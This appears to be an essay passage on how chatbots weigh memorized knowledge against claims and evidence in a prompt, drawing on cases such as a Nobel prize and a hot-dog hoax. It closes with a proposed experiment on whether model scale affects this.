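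A general tendency to trust or distrust the prompt can't explain both the Nobel and hot-dog cases. In January, a user gave ChatGPT a true sentence from a major newspaper, and ChatGPT rejected it. The sentence contradicted what the model had memorized. In February, ChatGPT repeated a joke from an article on a personal website, which it had found through a search and which contradicted nothing it had memorized.

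Chatbots did better against false political claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

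Rejecting the premise was correct in this case, although the response looks much like Perplexity's denial of the Maduro news. Searching before answering is therefore a better remedy than training chatbots to accept whatever a user asserts, provided the search finds more reliable sources than Germain's website.

### What is missing from these reports

None of these cases compares models of known size, and the chatbots also differ in their search tools and system prompts. The cases therefore don't show whether model size helped Claude avoid the Maduro error and the hot-dog hoax.

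The public also sees mostly the striking failures. If a million people ask a chatbot about a news event and it wrongly denies the event to one in a thousand of them, a thousand people can post screenshots. Those posts would look the same if the chatbot had denied the event to everyone. NPR and NewsGuard avoided this problem by choosing their questions in advance, but their test wasn't designed to compare model sizes either.

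The observations are also hard to repeat. Marcus tried the Maduro question a couple of hours after reading about it and concluded that OpenAI had apparently already fixed the problem, but ChatGPT may instead have run a search the second time. When Republic World (2026) put questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, most of them answered accurately, but it published its results two days after the event. Fixes aren't always quick, though. Users had been reporting the AI Overview's calendar error for more than a week when Futurism tried it.

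### Turning the Nobel case into a test of scale

A researcher could recreate Earp's exchange with open models, which stay the same after release. The models should come from one family, span a wide range of sizes, and share training text and later tuning. The test would need several hundred facts that changed after the training text ends, such as officeholders and sports champions, rather than a single prize. It should include only facts for which every model knows the old answer.

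Each model would get the same system prompt with the same date, and fixed pages would replace live search. The researcher would then ask each question in four ways:

| Added to the question | What it means if the model gives the old answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model has memorized the old fact |
| The user's statement of the change | It disbelieved the user |
| A news report pasted by the user | It rejected the pasted evidence |
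| The same report as a search result | It rejected the retrieved evidence |

Half of the changes should be invented, and every change should appear twice, attributed once to a news agency and once to an unknown personal website. A model that relies too heavily on memorized knowledge would reject both versions, and one that relies too heavily on the prompt would accept both. A model that takes proper account of a source's reliability would accept the agency's version more often. The models should have no way to tell which changes are real, so if one accepts the real changes more often than the invented ones, its training text probably included some of the events.

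The researcher should record the probabilities each model assigns to the old and new answers, as well as the text it writes. If the larger models kept the old answer more often, those probabilities would show whether they started with a stronger prior or were influenced less by the same report.
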